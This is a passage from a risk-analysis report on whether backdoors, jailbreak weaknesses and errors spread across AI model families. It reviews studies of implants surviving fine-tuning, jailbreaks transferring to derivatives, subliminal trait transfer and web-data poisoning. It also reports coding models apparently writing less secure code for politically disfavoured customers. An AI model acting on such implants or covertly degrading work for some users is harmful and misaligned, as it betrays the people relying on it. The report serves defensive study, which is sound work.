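NeuBA's highest success rate was 88%, for offensive language, but the rate was already 31% with an unmodified model, so the implant added 57 percentage points. It added 68 points for short film-review sentences but only 2 for full film reviews, where its effect had practically disappeared. Across the nine tasks, NeuBA succeeded 45% of the time on average, compared with 11% for the unmodified model.

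NeuBA's results for film reviews also show how much survival can vary between similar tasks. Both models had to judge whether the writer liked a film, one from sentences and the other from full reviews. The gap may exist because the trigger has more text to compete with in a full review. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, since both POR implants worked almost perfectly on full reviews.

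Accuracy on normal inputs did not reveal the implant either. The model with the NeuBA implant classified 91.9% of film-review sentences correctly, against 92.7% for the clean model, and on some tasks it was slightly more accurate. A company that tested its spam filter only on ordinary emails would not notice anything wrong.

BERT is tiny by current standards and produces labels instead of conversation, so these percentages may not apply to a modern chat model. The more general finding is that an attacker can affect most of the later tasks without knowing anything about them, which was the least certain step in the claim that one implant can affect many derivatives.

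### Weaknesses that nobody planted

A derivative can also inherit its base's ordinary weaknesses. The best-studied example is vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts worded so that a model answers a harmful request it would normally refuse.

*One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether derivatives inherit weaknesses from the models they are fine-tuned from, using eight chat models from the Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen, Gemma and Baichuan families. Developers had already trained these models to refuse harmful requests, so the weaknesses may come from that training as well as from the underlying base. The researchers fine-tuned each model separately on five ordinary datasets for following instructions, programming or mathematics, producing 40 derivatives. They then counted how many of 100 harmful prompts worked on both the original model and its derivative.

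When a standard search method used only the original model, 9% to 40% of the prompts it found also worked on that model's derivatives, with an average of 22%. Results varied widely by model and method. Prompts from another search method, AutoDAN, worked in 3% of attempts against derivatives of one Llama model and 79% against derivatives of a DeepSeek model.

Tan and colleagues also developed a stronger method that looks for prompts likely to survive fine-tuning. It succeeded 63% to 89% of the time, averaging 76%. In each test, the attacker had access to the original model and four of its derivatives but not to the fifth, which was the target. An attacker could make such derivatives at home. The results show that derivatives of one model share weaknesses that an attacker can learn from some and use on another, though this differs from taking a finished prompt from one derivative and trying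 it on another.

A successful attack on a derivative does not prove that it inherited a specific weakness, because fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals in general. Two other results make inheritance the better explanation. The derivatives still usually refused a well-known role-play prompt written without knowledge of the parent model, which succeeded at most 9% of the time. Prompts developed on a derivative's own parent also worked much better than prompts developed on unrelated models.

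The researchers also found signs of the shared weakness inside the original model. A simple classifier could use that model's internal activity on a prompt to predict, with about 75% accuracy, whether the prompt would work on a derivative that was not in the classifier's training data. This was true even when the derivative specialised in mathematics and the classifier had been trained only on derivatives for other tasks.

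### When a shared base does not produce shared errors

People look for jailbreaks by searching for a common weakness, so ordinary mistakes could be shared to a different degree. Suppose three employers screen job applicants with three derivatives of one model. If the derivatives make the same mistakes, all three will reject the same good applicants, most of whom would pass at least one screen if the mistakes were independent.

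In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani, Creel and colleagues tested whether models that share a component are more likely to all fail the same person. They divided the observed rate of these shared failures by the rate expected if the models failed independently. For example, if two models each fail 10% of people, both would fail 1% of people if their failures were independent. If both actually fail 3%, the ratio is 3.

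Sharing training data usually raised this ratio. The researchers trained small models on records about German borrowers and the American population. In one condition the models learned from the same records, and in the other from separate samples of the same dataset. Accuracy was almost identical in both, but models trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often. Some comparisons showed no difference or the opposite result.

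Sharing a base model had a less consistent effect. In the image experiment, two models had to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Their errors coincided most when the researchers trained both models from scratch on those photographs. The researchers had expected the most overlap when both models came from CLIP, an image model that OpenAI trained on a very large collection of pictures and captions. They suggested that CLIP's broader training had kept its derivatives from learning the quirks of the celebrity dataset.

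The method of adapting the base also affected how often errors coincided. For both images and text, errors coincided more when only a small classifier was trained on top of a frozen base than when fine-tuning changed all the weights. But the number of changed weights did not reliably predict the overlap. In the text experiment, a method that left 99.92% of the base's weights unchanged produced about as much overlap as full fine-tuning.

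This weakens the idea that derivatives of one base will fail together at everything. An implanted behaviour is a specific response the base has already learned, and a jailbreak exploits refusals the original model learned. An error in detecting a necklace, by contrast, also depends on the photographs used to train the derivative. However, Bommasani and colleagues compared derivatives of CLIP with models trained from scratch on a small dataset, an option few users of open-weight models would choose. They did not compare derivatives of one base with derivatives of two different bases.

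### Coding models that write weaker code for some customers

Reports about Chinese coding models suggest that widely used weights may already contain a harmful behaviour of this kind. The first detailed test was CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The company ran the full DeepSeek-R1 model itself, without the filters that DeepSeek might add to its app, and gave it 50 programming tasks. For each task, it varied only the description of the customer, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. The model attempted each task five times with each of 121 descriptions.

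When prompts contained no politically sensitive phrases, 19% of R1's answers had serious vulnerabilities. When the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%, a relative increase of 43%. Mentions of Uyghurs and the Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to less secure code. R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for the Falun Gong, sometimes after writing out a full plan for the code in its reasoning.

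The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Each version of the description produced 250 answers. If the 19% baseline also comes from 250 answers, and the answers are independent, chance would produce a gap that large in about 3% of comparisons. With 120 versions compared with the baseline, three or four such gaps could appear by chance. Another AI model graded the code's security, and its verdicts on whether code was vulnerable matched a human's in 91% of 85 checked cases. The bad results were concentrated on topics that Beijing considers sensitive, and that pattern is more persuasive than any one percentage.

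Two later tests found related effects in other models. Booz Allen (2026), an American consulting firm that works for the US government, ran more than 2,800 trials with four Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its *What's in America's Code Technical Appendix* reports that three of the Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the user appeared to work for the American government. Fox News gives the increases as 130% for Qwen, 20% for MiniMax and 5% for DeepSeek. The fourth, Moonshot's Kimi, hardly changed, and Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* reports that its code had the fewest vulnerabilities of all five models.

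The other test comes from Hirundo, a company that sells modified versions of models. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) describes how the company repeatedly asked Qwen3-Coder to build the same web service for different customers. It then attacked each running service with ready-made exploits, which is a more direct measure than an AI judge's opinion. Services for an American defence contractor were 19% more likely to have an exploitable hole than services for a Chinese one. Those for a Hong Kong democracy group were 28% more likely to let users read each other's secrets.

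These are relative differences from a single programming task, with 190 services for each named customer, and Hirundo has an interest in the result because it sells the remedy. CrowdStrike had already shown that the behaviour is in R1's weights by running them without outside filters, although Luria presents Hirundo's study as the first proof.

The two later tests used newer models than CrowdStrike did, and their customers were mostly governments and contractors instead of religious or ethnic groups. They independently support the general claim that some Chinese models write weaker code for certain customers, but they don't confirm the size of the effect in R1. The 5% increase for a later DeepSeek model suggests that the effect can differ a lot between models from the same developer.

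### Implant or side effect

None of this shows that anyone planted the behaviour. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained its model to write insecure code, and considered a side effect more plausible. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training for this may have taught R1 to connect certain groups with something bad, which could then have affected the code it wrote. Researchers have observed similar effects elsewhere and call them emergent misalignment, where training a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly in other areas.

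Several findings fit this explanation. The effect is a modest shift in a rate, while the experimental backdoors that researchers tuned for effectiveness worked almost every time at release. It appears across a range of political subjects instead of in response to one secret phrase. Hirundo reports that all the gaps disappeared after it removed the model's political training, which would be surprising if somebody had planted a separate backdoor. But a careful attacker might prefer a modest shift because it is harder to notice, and removing political behaviour could damage a backdoor by accident.

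The results for American government users are harder to explain by censorship, since writing an admin page for an agency isn't a forbidden subject in China. A prompt about a government agency may instead lead some models to write longer and more complicated programs, with more room for mistakes. Claude's code became more secure with the same prompt, so this would have to affect only some models.

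Whether a derivative inherits the behaviour matters more to its users than the cause. The best evidence that it can is a brief remark in CrowdStrike's study that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B showed largely the same pattern, often in a more extreme form. That model's weights came from Meta, so it most likely acquired the behaviour from training on R1's answers. If so, a fault can cross from one model family to another, and checking only the descendants of R1's weights would miss some of the affected models.

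### How high the inheritance rate is

The success rates in these experiments measure the share of triggered prompts that work on one derivative. The inheritance rate is the share of derivatives on which the backdoor still works, so it depends on how high a success rate counts as working. If a backdoor in a bank's model succeeds 20% of the time, an attacker with ten attempts will probably get through, but an attacker with only one will probably fail.

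The table counts an implant as working if the intended behavior occurs more often than in a clean model, by at least 10 percentage points under the lenient standard and at least 50 under the strict one. For implants that produce a canned refusal or reveal a system prompt, the table assumes that a clean model would practically never do so. The count leaves out direct edits to the weights, because it is uncertain how often a clean model would show the same behavior.

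| Implant | Derivatives tested | Works, lenient standard | Works, strict standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuBA (Zhao and colleagues) | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| POR, version 1 (Zhao and colleagues) | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| POR, version 2 (Zhao and colleagues) | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Fixed trigger (Cui and colleagues) | 3 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| Trigger tuned for release (Cui and colleagues) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Designed to survive (Cui and colleagues) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
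| Length trigger (Wen and colleagues) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In total, implants worked in 33 or 34 of 37 derivatives (about 90%) by the lenient standard and in 22 (59%) by the strict one. A reasonable range for the inheritance rate is therefore 0.6 to 0.9 if the attacker wants the implant to reach derivatives. The rate could be close to zero for a simple implant that nobody designed to last. Anyone who compromised a major base would probably want to reach its derivatives, so the higher range is safer for planning.

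The average jailbreak success rates that Tan and colleagues report set a lower limit on how many derivatives inherit the vulnerability. The average for the five derivatives of one Llama model was 62.6%, so the five rates add up to 313%. Since no rate can exceed 100%, at least four of the five must be above zero. The same calculation for all eight models shows that the stronger method worked at least sometimes on 35 or more of the 40 derivatives. That is an inheritance rate of at least 0.88, by the very lenient standard that any success counts.

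These ranges come from small models and short fine-tunes. The tested models had at most a few billion parameters, while companies run models with tens or hundreds of billions. Cui and colleagues' tests on two Qwen models suggest that simple implants fade faster in larger models, but two sizes can't establish a trend. The fine-tuning used standard academic datasets. A developer who trains a base on a new language for weeks would change the weights far more, and an implant might not survive that.

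The experiments also leave out much of what people do with open-weight models. Adapters make up 70% of Qwen's derivatives, but Cui and colleagues tested only full fine-tuning and partial freezing. The 37 derivatives include no merges, no quantised copies and no derivatives of derivatives. Quantised copies should have an inheritance rate near one, since they stay close to the base. The rate for merges is harder to guess. To measure the rate properly, researchers would have to put a harmless marker into a popular base, adapt it with the methods people on Hugging Face use, and weight the results by how widely people use each type of derivative.

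## Whether different base families fail independently

A company that runs half its systems on Qwen and half on Llama gains protection only if the two families tend to fail at different times. They will rarely fail together if their faults are independent, but the second family adds no protection if it shares every fault of the first. Real families are somewhere between these extremes, depending on the kind of fault.

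### Programs written by separate teams

Software engineers have studied this problem since the 1980s through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a voter takes the majority's answer. Airbus used two separately written programs in the flap controls of its A310, and Swedish State Railways used two for signals around Gothenburg, where any disagreement between them turned the lights red. In theory, if three versions each failed independently on one input in a thousand, a majority would fail on only about three inputs in a million.

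Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a small missile-defence program, which decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a trusted reference program.

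Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 gave the right answer on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed together. The students also gave surprisingly similar accounts of which parts they had found hardest. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had misdescribed it.

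Separate teams can fail together without copying from each other, simply because some inputs are hard for everyone. Two researchers, Eckhardt and Lee, put this in mathematical form, and Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies their model to AI systems that write and check code. Let θ(x) be the chance that a program fails on input x. Two programs written separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so their joint failure rate over all inputs is

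E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the joint failure rate if failures are independent. The second is the variance in difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a tenth of those and never on the rest. Each program then fails on 0.1% of inputs, so if failures were independent, both would fail on one input in a million. The true rate is 0.01 × 0.1², or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times higher.

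If the two programs come from different kinds of author, the variance becomes a covariance, which measures how far the inputs that are hard for one are also hard for the other. In principle the covariance can be negative, and the two programs then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. This would happen if, for example, Qwen failed only on inputs that are easy for Llama.

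### The experiment repeated with AI-written code

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the same missile-defence specification to AI models (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They used 23 models through five coding tools, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and asked each model to write the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. These 48 programs were then run on a million random inputs, and 27 of them never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, 3.7 times the roughly 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

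Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometric mistake. Parts of the specification require checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be far larger than the smallest circle containing them, especially when the points lie almost in a straight line.

The mistake appeared in programs written with different companies' models. Among the 21 programs that failed, 121 of the 210 possible pairs (58%) failed on exactly the same inputs. The share was 65% for pairs made with the same coding tool and 55% for pairs made with different ones. Each tool mostly ran one developer's models, so the difference between these shares roughly measures the effect of changing developer, which was small.

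Voting still reduced failures. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average and a group of three on 131, which Ron and colleagues present as strong evidence that N-version programming with AI is useful. But this comparison overstates the benefit, because one bad program failed on 10,469 inputs. Leaving it out would have cut the average for single programs to about 173. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, presumably because two of their members shared the circle mistake and outvoted the third. None of the 11 programs that entered through OpenAI's Codex failed on any input, so someone who had picked that one supplier would have done better than someone who mixed five. But nobody could have known beforehand which supplier to pick, and that uncertainty is the usual reason for spreading a risk.

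*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 224 programming-contest problems rather than a single specification. It covered twelve models, including ones from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek lines. For each pair of solutions, the researchers counted the tests that both failed. If failures were independent, a solution that fails Fᵢ of T tests and another that fails Fⱼ would share FᵢFⱼ/T failures on average. Two solutions that each fail 6 of 30 tests, for example, would share an average of 1.2 failures. About 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance. On edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size, the figure rose to 72%.

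Nogueira and colleagues also compared the improvement from voting with the improvement it would have brought if errors were independent. Groups of five solutions from a single model achieved 24% of that theoretical gain, and groups that mixed models achieved 44%. Changing the wording of the prompt made almost no difference.

However, the mixed groups were less reliable in absolute terms, solving 91% of problems compared with 94% for groups drawn from one model. Weak models produced fewer solutions that passed the basic entry tests, so most of the single-model groups came from strong models, which probably explains the difference. As with Codex, using a better model improved reliability more than using a more varied group.

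### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 349 models from a Hugging Face leaderboard and of 71 models from HELM, a set of tests run by Stanford University. When both models in a pair got a HELM question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if models picked wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face questions, which usually have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

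Models with the same developer or architecture were more likely to give the same wrong answers. In the Hugging Face data, two models of average accuracy that shared neither gave the same wrong answer to about 40% of the questions they both missed. A shared developer added 6.6 percentage points and a shared architecture added 7.6. Models that share both usually belong to one family, so moving to another family would lower the agreement from roughly 54% to 40%, which is still about three times the random rate.

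Some pairs of models agreed so closely that they may have a common origin. When Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer, palmyra-x-v3, were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them, so a buyer would have counted them as two suppliers.

More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different developers. Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same pattern using a measure that corrects for accuracy and uses the probability a model assigns to each option. They also found that instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, strengthens the trend. If the trend continues, model families will fail less independently as they improve.

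Results from coding show the opposite pattern. Nogueira and colleagues found that strong models' failures were less like those of other models, while weak models from different developers often failed the same tests. But choosing the same wrong option in an exam is different from failing the same test in a program, and newer models have since overtaken those used in both studies. It is therefore too early to say that progress generally makes families more alike.

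In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their forecasting errors. If three forecasts are equally accurate and their errors have correlation r, averaging them leaves (1 + 2r)/3 of the error variance of a single forecast. With r = 0.77, averaging removes only 15% of the variance, compared with 67% if the errors were independent.

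Part of this correlation arises because Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. Two forecasters who put every event at about 50% would have almost perfectly correlated errors even without a shared bias, because their errors would depend almost entirely on the same outcomes.

### What counts as more agreement than chance

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) write in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that this difficulty affects most research on correlated errors. They argue that researchers must choose how much agreement to expect before they can call it excessive, and that this choice can determine the result. Nikhil Garg also worked on the 2025 study of exam answers.

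The simplest baseline uses only accuracy. If two models are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, they are both right or both wrong with probability p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). For two models that each answer 80% of questions correctly, the baseline predicts that both are right on 64% of questions and both are wrong on 4%, for a total of 68%.

Now suppose that 50 of the questions are easy, so both models always get them right, and 50 are hard, so each model gets them right 60% of the time, independently of the other. Overall accuracy is still 80%, but the expected counts change.

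| Outcome, out of 100 questions | Baseline using accuracy only | Baseline that allows for difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 68 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 8 |
| Total agreement | 68 | 76 |

Observed counts of 76 agreements and 8 joint errors would be eight more agreements and twice as many joint errors as expected under the first baseline, but they would match the second. This is Eckhardt and Lee's effect again, with exam questions as the inputs instead of radar readings.

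Jo and colleagues reanalysed the HELM and Hugging Face answers with a standard method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty. In most cases the excess agreement shrank sharply, and in some it became slightly negative. On this reading, the models agree mainly because some questions are easy and others are hard.

Jo and colleagues' next experiment undermines that reading. The method estimates each question's difficulty from the models' own answers, so if every model has the same blind spot, the questions in it look hard. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their design and training, the correlation almost vanished. When they added models from other companies, the correlation returned. A population in which every model was alike would therefore look free of monoculture. They also prove that a flexible enough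 baseline can make any pattern of agreement look independent.

For someone deciding whether to use a second family, the choice of baseline matters less than this suggests. If a hospital's two models both miss a diagnosis, the harm is the same whether the case was hard or the models had learned from the same flawed text. In the example above, the figure to plan with is the 8% chance that both models fail. The cause does matter when choosing a remedy. Another family of similar quality won't help much with questions that are hard for every model, but it could help with a gap in one developer's data.

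Comparing pairs of models within a family to pairs across families on the same questions also avoids much of the problem, because the difficulty is the same for both. In such comparisons, agreement on wrong answers falls from about 54% within families to 40% across them, and the benefit of voting rises from 24% to 44%. Both results suggest that using a different family gives partial protection against ordinary errors.

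### How many attacks it takes to break a pool

An attacker doesn't wait for errors to coincide, but looks for a prompt that works on many models. A few prompts might be enough to defeat a whole market of differently named models, or each model might need its own. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, propose a measure that tells these cases apart. For a pool of M models, systemic adversarial robustness is

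SAR = k / M,

where k is the smallest number of distinct attacks that together compromise a chosen share of the pool. Suppose the pool has eight models and the chosen share is all of them. If one prompt breaks five models and another breaks the remaining three, SAR is 2/8 = 0.25. If each model needs its own attack, SAR is 1.

Finding the true minimum would take too long because it requires searching combinations of every possible prompt. Instead, the researchers searched for a prompt that breaks as many models as possible, set those models aside, and repeated the search on the rest. The result can overstate the minimum but never understate it. In a preliminary test with small programs that read handwritten digits, pools with more varied designs and training had higher scores, as the case for diversity would predict.

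The main experiment tested what happens when different models learn from the same teacher. The researchers trained every model in a pool on text generated by DeepSeek-R1, then on text from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. At each stage, they counted how many attacks it took to break every model in the pool, averaged over a set of harmful requests. Each attack in this comparison was a string of text added to the request.

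| Pool | Original models | After training on R1 | After further training on Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five Qwen models and one Llama model | 3.258 | 3.072 | 1.728 |
| Eight models from five developers | 5.408 | 4.072 | 3.824 |

For the pool of six, SAR fell from 0.54 to 0.51 after training on R1 alone, then to 0.29 when Opus 4.6 was added. For the pool of eight, it fell from 0.68 to 0.51 and then to 0.48. The pool of eight has more developers and scored higher at the start and the end, which suggests that diversity helps, but the two pools were level after training on R1 alone. The pools also contain different models, so the number of developers may not explain the gap. R1 caused most of the drop in the pool of eight and Opus 4.6 caused most of it in the pool of six, so neither teacher was consistently worse.

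Fine-tuning often weakens a model's refusals, which could explain part of the fall, because a model that answers the plain harmful request counts as broken even without an attack. The researchers' test on ten small models suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. After training on R1's text, the models' average individual robustness fell by 5.3%, while SAR for breaking 85% of the pool fell by 15.0%. A comparison pool in which each model learned from a different teacher would better separate the effect of weaker refusals from the effect of sharing a teacher.

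These results concern hostile prompts, which exploit weaknesses that nobody planted. They provide little evidence about implanted behaviours. Someone who plants a backdoor already knows the trigger, so the number of attacks an outsider would need doesn't show whether other models have the same backdoor.

### Data, designs and teachers in common

Overlapping training data is the most obvious reason for families to fail alike, because all the large developers collect text from the public web. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) shows mathematically why different models trained on a shared dataset can all have the same gap. If a group makes up a fraction p of the population, a random sample of n people contains nobody from the group with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a group of one in a thousand and a sample of 1,000, that is 37%. Every model trained on that sample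 then lacks information about the group, however many models there are. Three models with independent samples of 1,000 would all miss the group only 5% of the time.

Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models. At least 62% of the programs had vulnerabilities, and the models made broadly the same mistakes, which are also common in the human-written code they learned from.

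Almost all families also use transformers, the type of neural network behind current chatbots, and developers use similar methods after initial training to make the models helpful and polite. Spiro names the data, the architecture and this later training as possible reasons for the correlated forecasts, but his study cannot separate their effects.

Training on outputs from the same teacher models may be the fastest-growing link between base families. DeepSeek did this publicly when it used R1 to train versions of Qwen and Llama, but American security agencies say far more of it happens in secret. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, September 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models in breach of their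 terms of use. The agencies allege that Alibaba used Claude and GPT-5 to improve its models and that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

These are allegations by one government against its rival's companies, and some details are inconsistent. The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, after the alleged distillation period and months after R1 first came out in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but then their dates are wrong.

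If the general claim is true, a buyer who spreads systems across Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi gets less independence than they might expect from three different companies. Adding an American family might not help either, since the alleged teachers are American. The experiment with shared teachers suggests that an attacker would need fewer attacks to break all of them.

The advisory could also create a new common cause of failure. It recommends that American companies "subtly alter responses" to accounts they suspect of distillation, so that the copied data is worth less. If Anthropic did this to several Chinese developers at once, their models could all learn the same altered behaviour. The agencies don't propose planting backdoors, but a company or an intruder could plant them the same way.

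### What could carry an implant between families

Training on another model's outputs can transfer traits that no reader would find in the text. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how they told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats, had it continue sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982, and then fine-tuned a student model on the numbers alone. The student sometimes picked up the obsession and, when asked for its favourite animal, replied "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" The effect appeared in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and other researchers later found it in one of Google's Gemma models.

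Cloud and colleagues found that the traits passed mainly between models with the same base, which suggests that a hidden behaviour is less likely to spread to other families that train on a compromised model's text. A plausible explanation is that the student and teacher share starting weights. If the teacher has weights W₀ + Δ and the student starts from W₀, imitating the teacher on almost any text moves the student's weights in the direction of Δ, so the student picks up the trait along with the teacher's other changes. A student from another family has unrelated starting weights, so it can learn to produce the same outputs through different changes, which need not include the trait.

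Subliminal learning is therefore mostly a danger within a model family. If someone trains one Qwen derivative on text from another, a hidden trait may carry over even after they filter out every suspicious sentence. The same text would be much less risky for a Llama model. The title of the 2026 paper attributes the effect to low-rank adaptation, the method behind most adapters. Even if that is right, many models could be exposed, because most of Qwen's derivatives are adapters.

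A student model trained on a teacher's answers can pick up behaviour that shows in those answers, even if the two models come from different base families. This probably happened with R1's weaker code for certain customers when DeepSeek trained a Llama model on R1's answers. A backdoor with a secret trigger is harder to pass on this way, because the teacher behaves normally unless the trigger appears in a prompt, and a developer who collects millions of answers is very unlikely to include a secret phrase by accident. A backdoor whose trigger comes up in normal use, such as a long input, would be easier to pass on because it would affect many of the answers that the student learned from.

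Poisoned web pages are a more direct route. An attacker can publish text that contains both the trigger and the desired response, then wait for several developers to collect it. Ghanem cites research by Carlini and colleagues that found poisoning web-scale datasets to be practical at modest cost. Whether Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek would all learn the behaviour depends on how often the poisoned text appears in each developer's data after filtering. Developers filter differently, so one campaign might affect some families and miss others.

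| Shared cause | Ordinary errors and weaknesses | Deliberate implants |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs that are hard for every model | Makes families fail together | Cannot carry an implant |
| Similar architecture | May make errors and attacks more alike | Cannot carry an implant, because a design contains no learned behaviour |
| Overlapping web data | Spreads the same gaps and mistakes | Can carry an implant if several developers collect the same poisoned text |
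| Common teacher, visible behaviour | Spreads the teacher's mistakes and makes shared attacks easier to find | Can carry an implant if the teacher's answers show it |
| Common teacher, hidden signals | Mainly a risk within one family | Mainly a risk within one family |

If a developer, or an intruder at the developer, puts an implant directly into one model's weights, it can't reach other families by any of these routes unless their developers train on that model's outputs. A second family protects best against this kind of implant. It protects less against a poisoned web page, and least against ordinary errors, which can coincide for all the reasons in the table. The common-cause fraction, the part of a family's failure probability that comes from causes striking all families at once, should therefore be smaller for these implants than for ordinary errors.

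Testing can't directly confirm that base families fail independently. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli of NASA argued that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for extremely rare failures, because nobody can run enough tests to observe them. A backdoor with a secret trigger is an extreme case. Two families could carry the same one, and a million random prompts would probably not reveal it in either. The belief that implanted backdoors seldom spread between families therefore rests on what is known about how they get into the weights, and it is only as reliable as the public record of who trained on whose data.

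## How diversity changes the blast radius

Spreading systems across more base families adds publishers and training runs that can go wrong, but fewer systems depend on each one. A small calculation shows how the two effects trade off. Its inputs are illustrative, because nobody knows how likely a popular base is to carry an implanted behaviour.

### The average and the spread

Let sᵢ be the share of deployed systems that use family i, so that the shares add up to one. Each family carries an implant with probability p, independently of the others, and an implant works in a fraction h of the family's derivatives. If Xᵢ is 1 when family i carries an implant and 0 when it doesn't, the affected share of all systems is

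L = h(s₁X₁ + s₂X₂ + s₃X₃ + …).

Each Xᵢ is p on average, so the expected value of L is h(s₁p + s₂p + …), which equals hp because the shares add up to one. The number of families doesn't change this value because every system has the same chance of being affected, whichever family it uses.

The variance, which measures how far L tends to stray from its average, does depend on the number of families. Since Xᵢ is only ever 0 or 1, Xᵢ² equals Xᵢ, and the variance of Xᵢ is p − p², or p(1 − p). Multiplying Xᵢ by hsᵢ multiplies its variance by h²sᵢ². The variances of independent quantities add up, so

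Var(L) = h²p(1 − p)(s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …).

The last bracket is one divided by the effective number of families, N. Doubling N therefore halves the variance without changing the average.

The table uses p = 0.02, which is an invented figure, and h = 1, the worst case, in which every derivative inherits the implant.

| Share of systems affected | Everyone on one family | Five equal families |
|---|---|---|
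| At least a fifth | 2% | 9.6% |
| At least two-fifths | 2% | 0.38% |
| At least three-fifths | 2% | less than 0.01% |
| All | 2% | about 3 in a billion |

The chance that all five families are clean is 0.98⁵, or 90.4%, so the chance that at least one carries an implant is 9.6%. There are ten ways to choose three families out of five, so the chance that exactly three carry an implant is 10 × 0.02³ × 0.98², or 0.0077%. The cases with four or five add almost nothing.

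Using five base-model families instead of one makes it nearly five times as likely that at least one contains an implant, but extremely unlikely that all five will fail together. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how harm grows with the share of systems affected.

### How harm grows with the affected share

If every affected system costs the same to fix, total harm is proportional to L. Expected harm is then proportional to hp, and diversity does not change it. This could be true of shops whose chatbots give customers bad discounts.

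Harm grows faster than the share of systems affected when the unaffected ones can cover for the rest. If a fifth of a region's hospitals lose their triage software, ambulances can take patients to the others, which isn't possible if every hospital loses it. Economists similarly argue that a financial system can absorb one bank failure but struggles when many banks fail together.

A simple model of this sets harm equal to L², so expected harm is the variance of L plus the square of its mean. For one family with p = 0.02 and h = 1, expected harm is 0.0196 + 0.0004 = 0.02. For five equal families, it is 0.0196/5 + 0.0004 = 0.00432, which is 78% lower.

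With h = 1, this number is also the chance that two systems picked at random are both affected. They share a family with probability 1/N, in which case both are affected with probability p. Otherwise, that probability is p². For five equal families, this gives 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.0004, which is again 0.00432.

The shares of new derivatives in February 2026, with N at about 2.0, give 0.0102, half the figure for a single family and more than twice the figure for five equal ones. Launching more small families would barely lower it, because Qwen's 69% alone contributes 0.476 to the sum of squares. N can't reach five while any family holds more than 45% of use, since 0.45² exceeds one-fifth.

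A lower inheritance rate reduces expected harm for any number of families. If h is 0.6, near the bottom of the range for implants designed to reach derivatives, the expected affected share falls from 2% to 1.2%, and the expected squared harm falls to 36% of its previous value. But with a single family, h would have to fall to about 0.46 to reduce expected squared harm as much as spreading over five families does.

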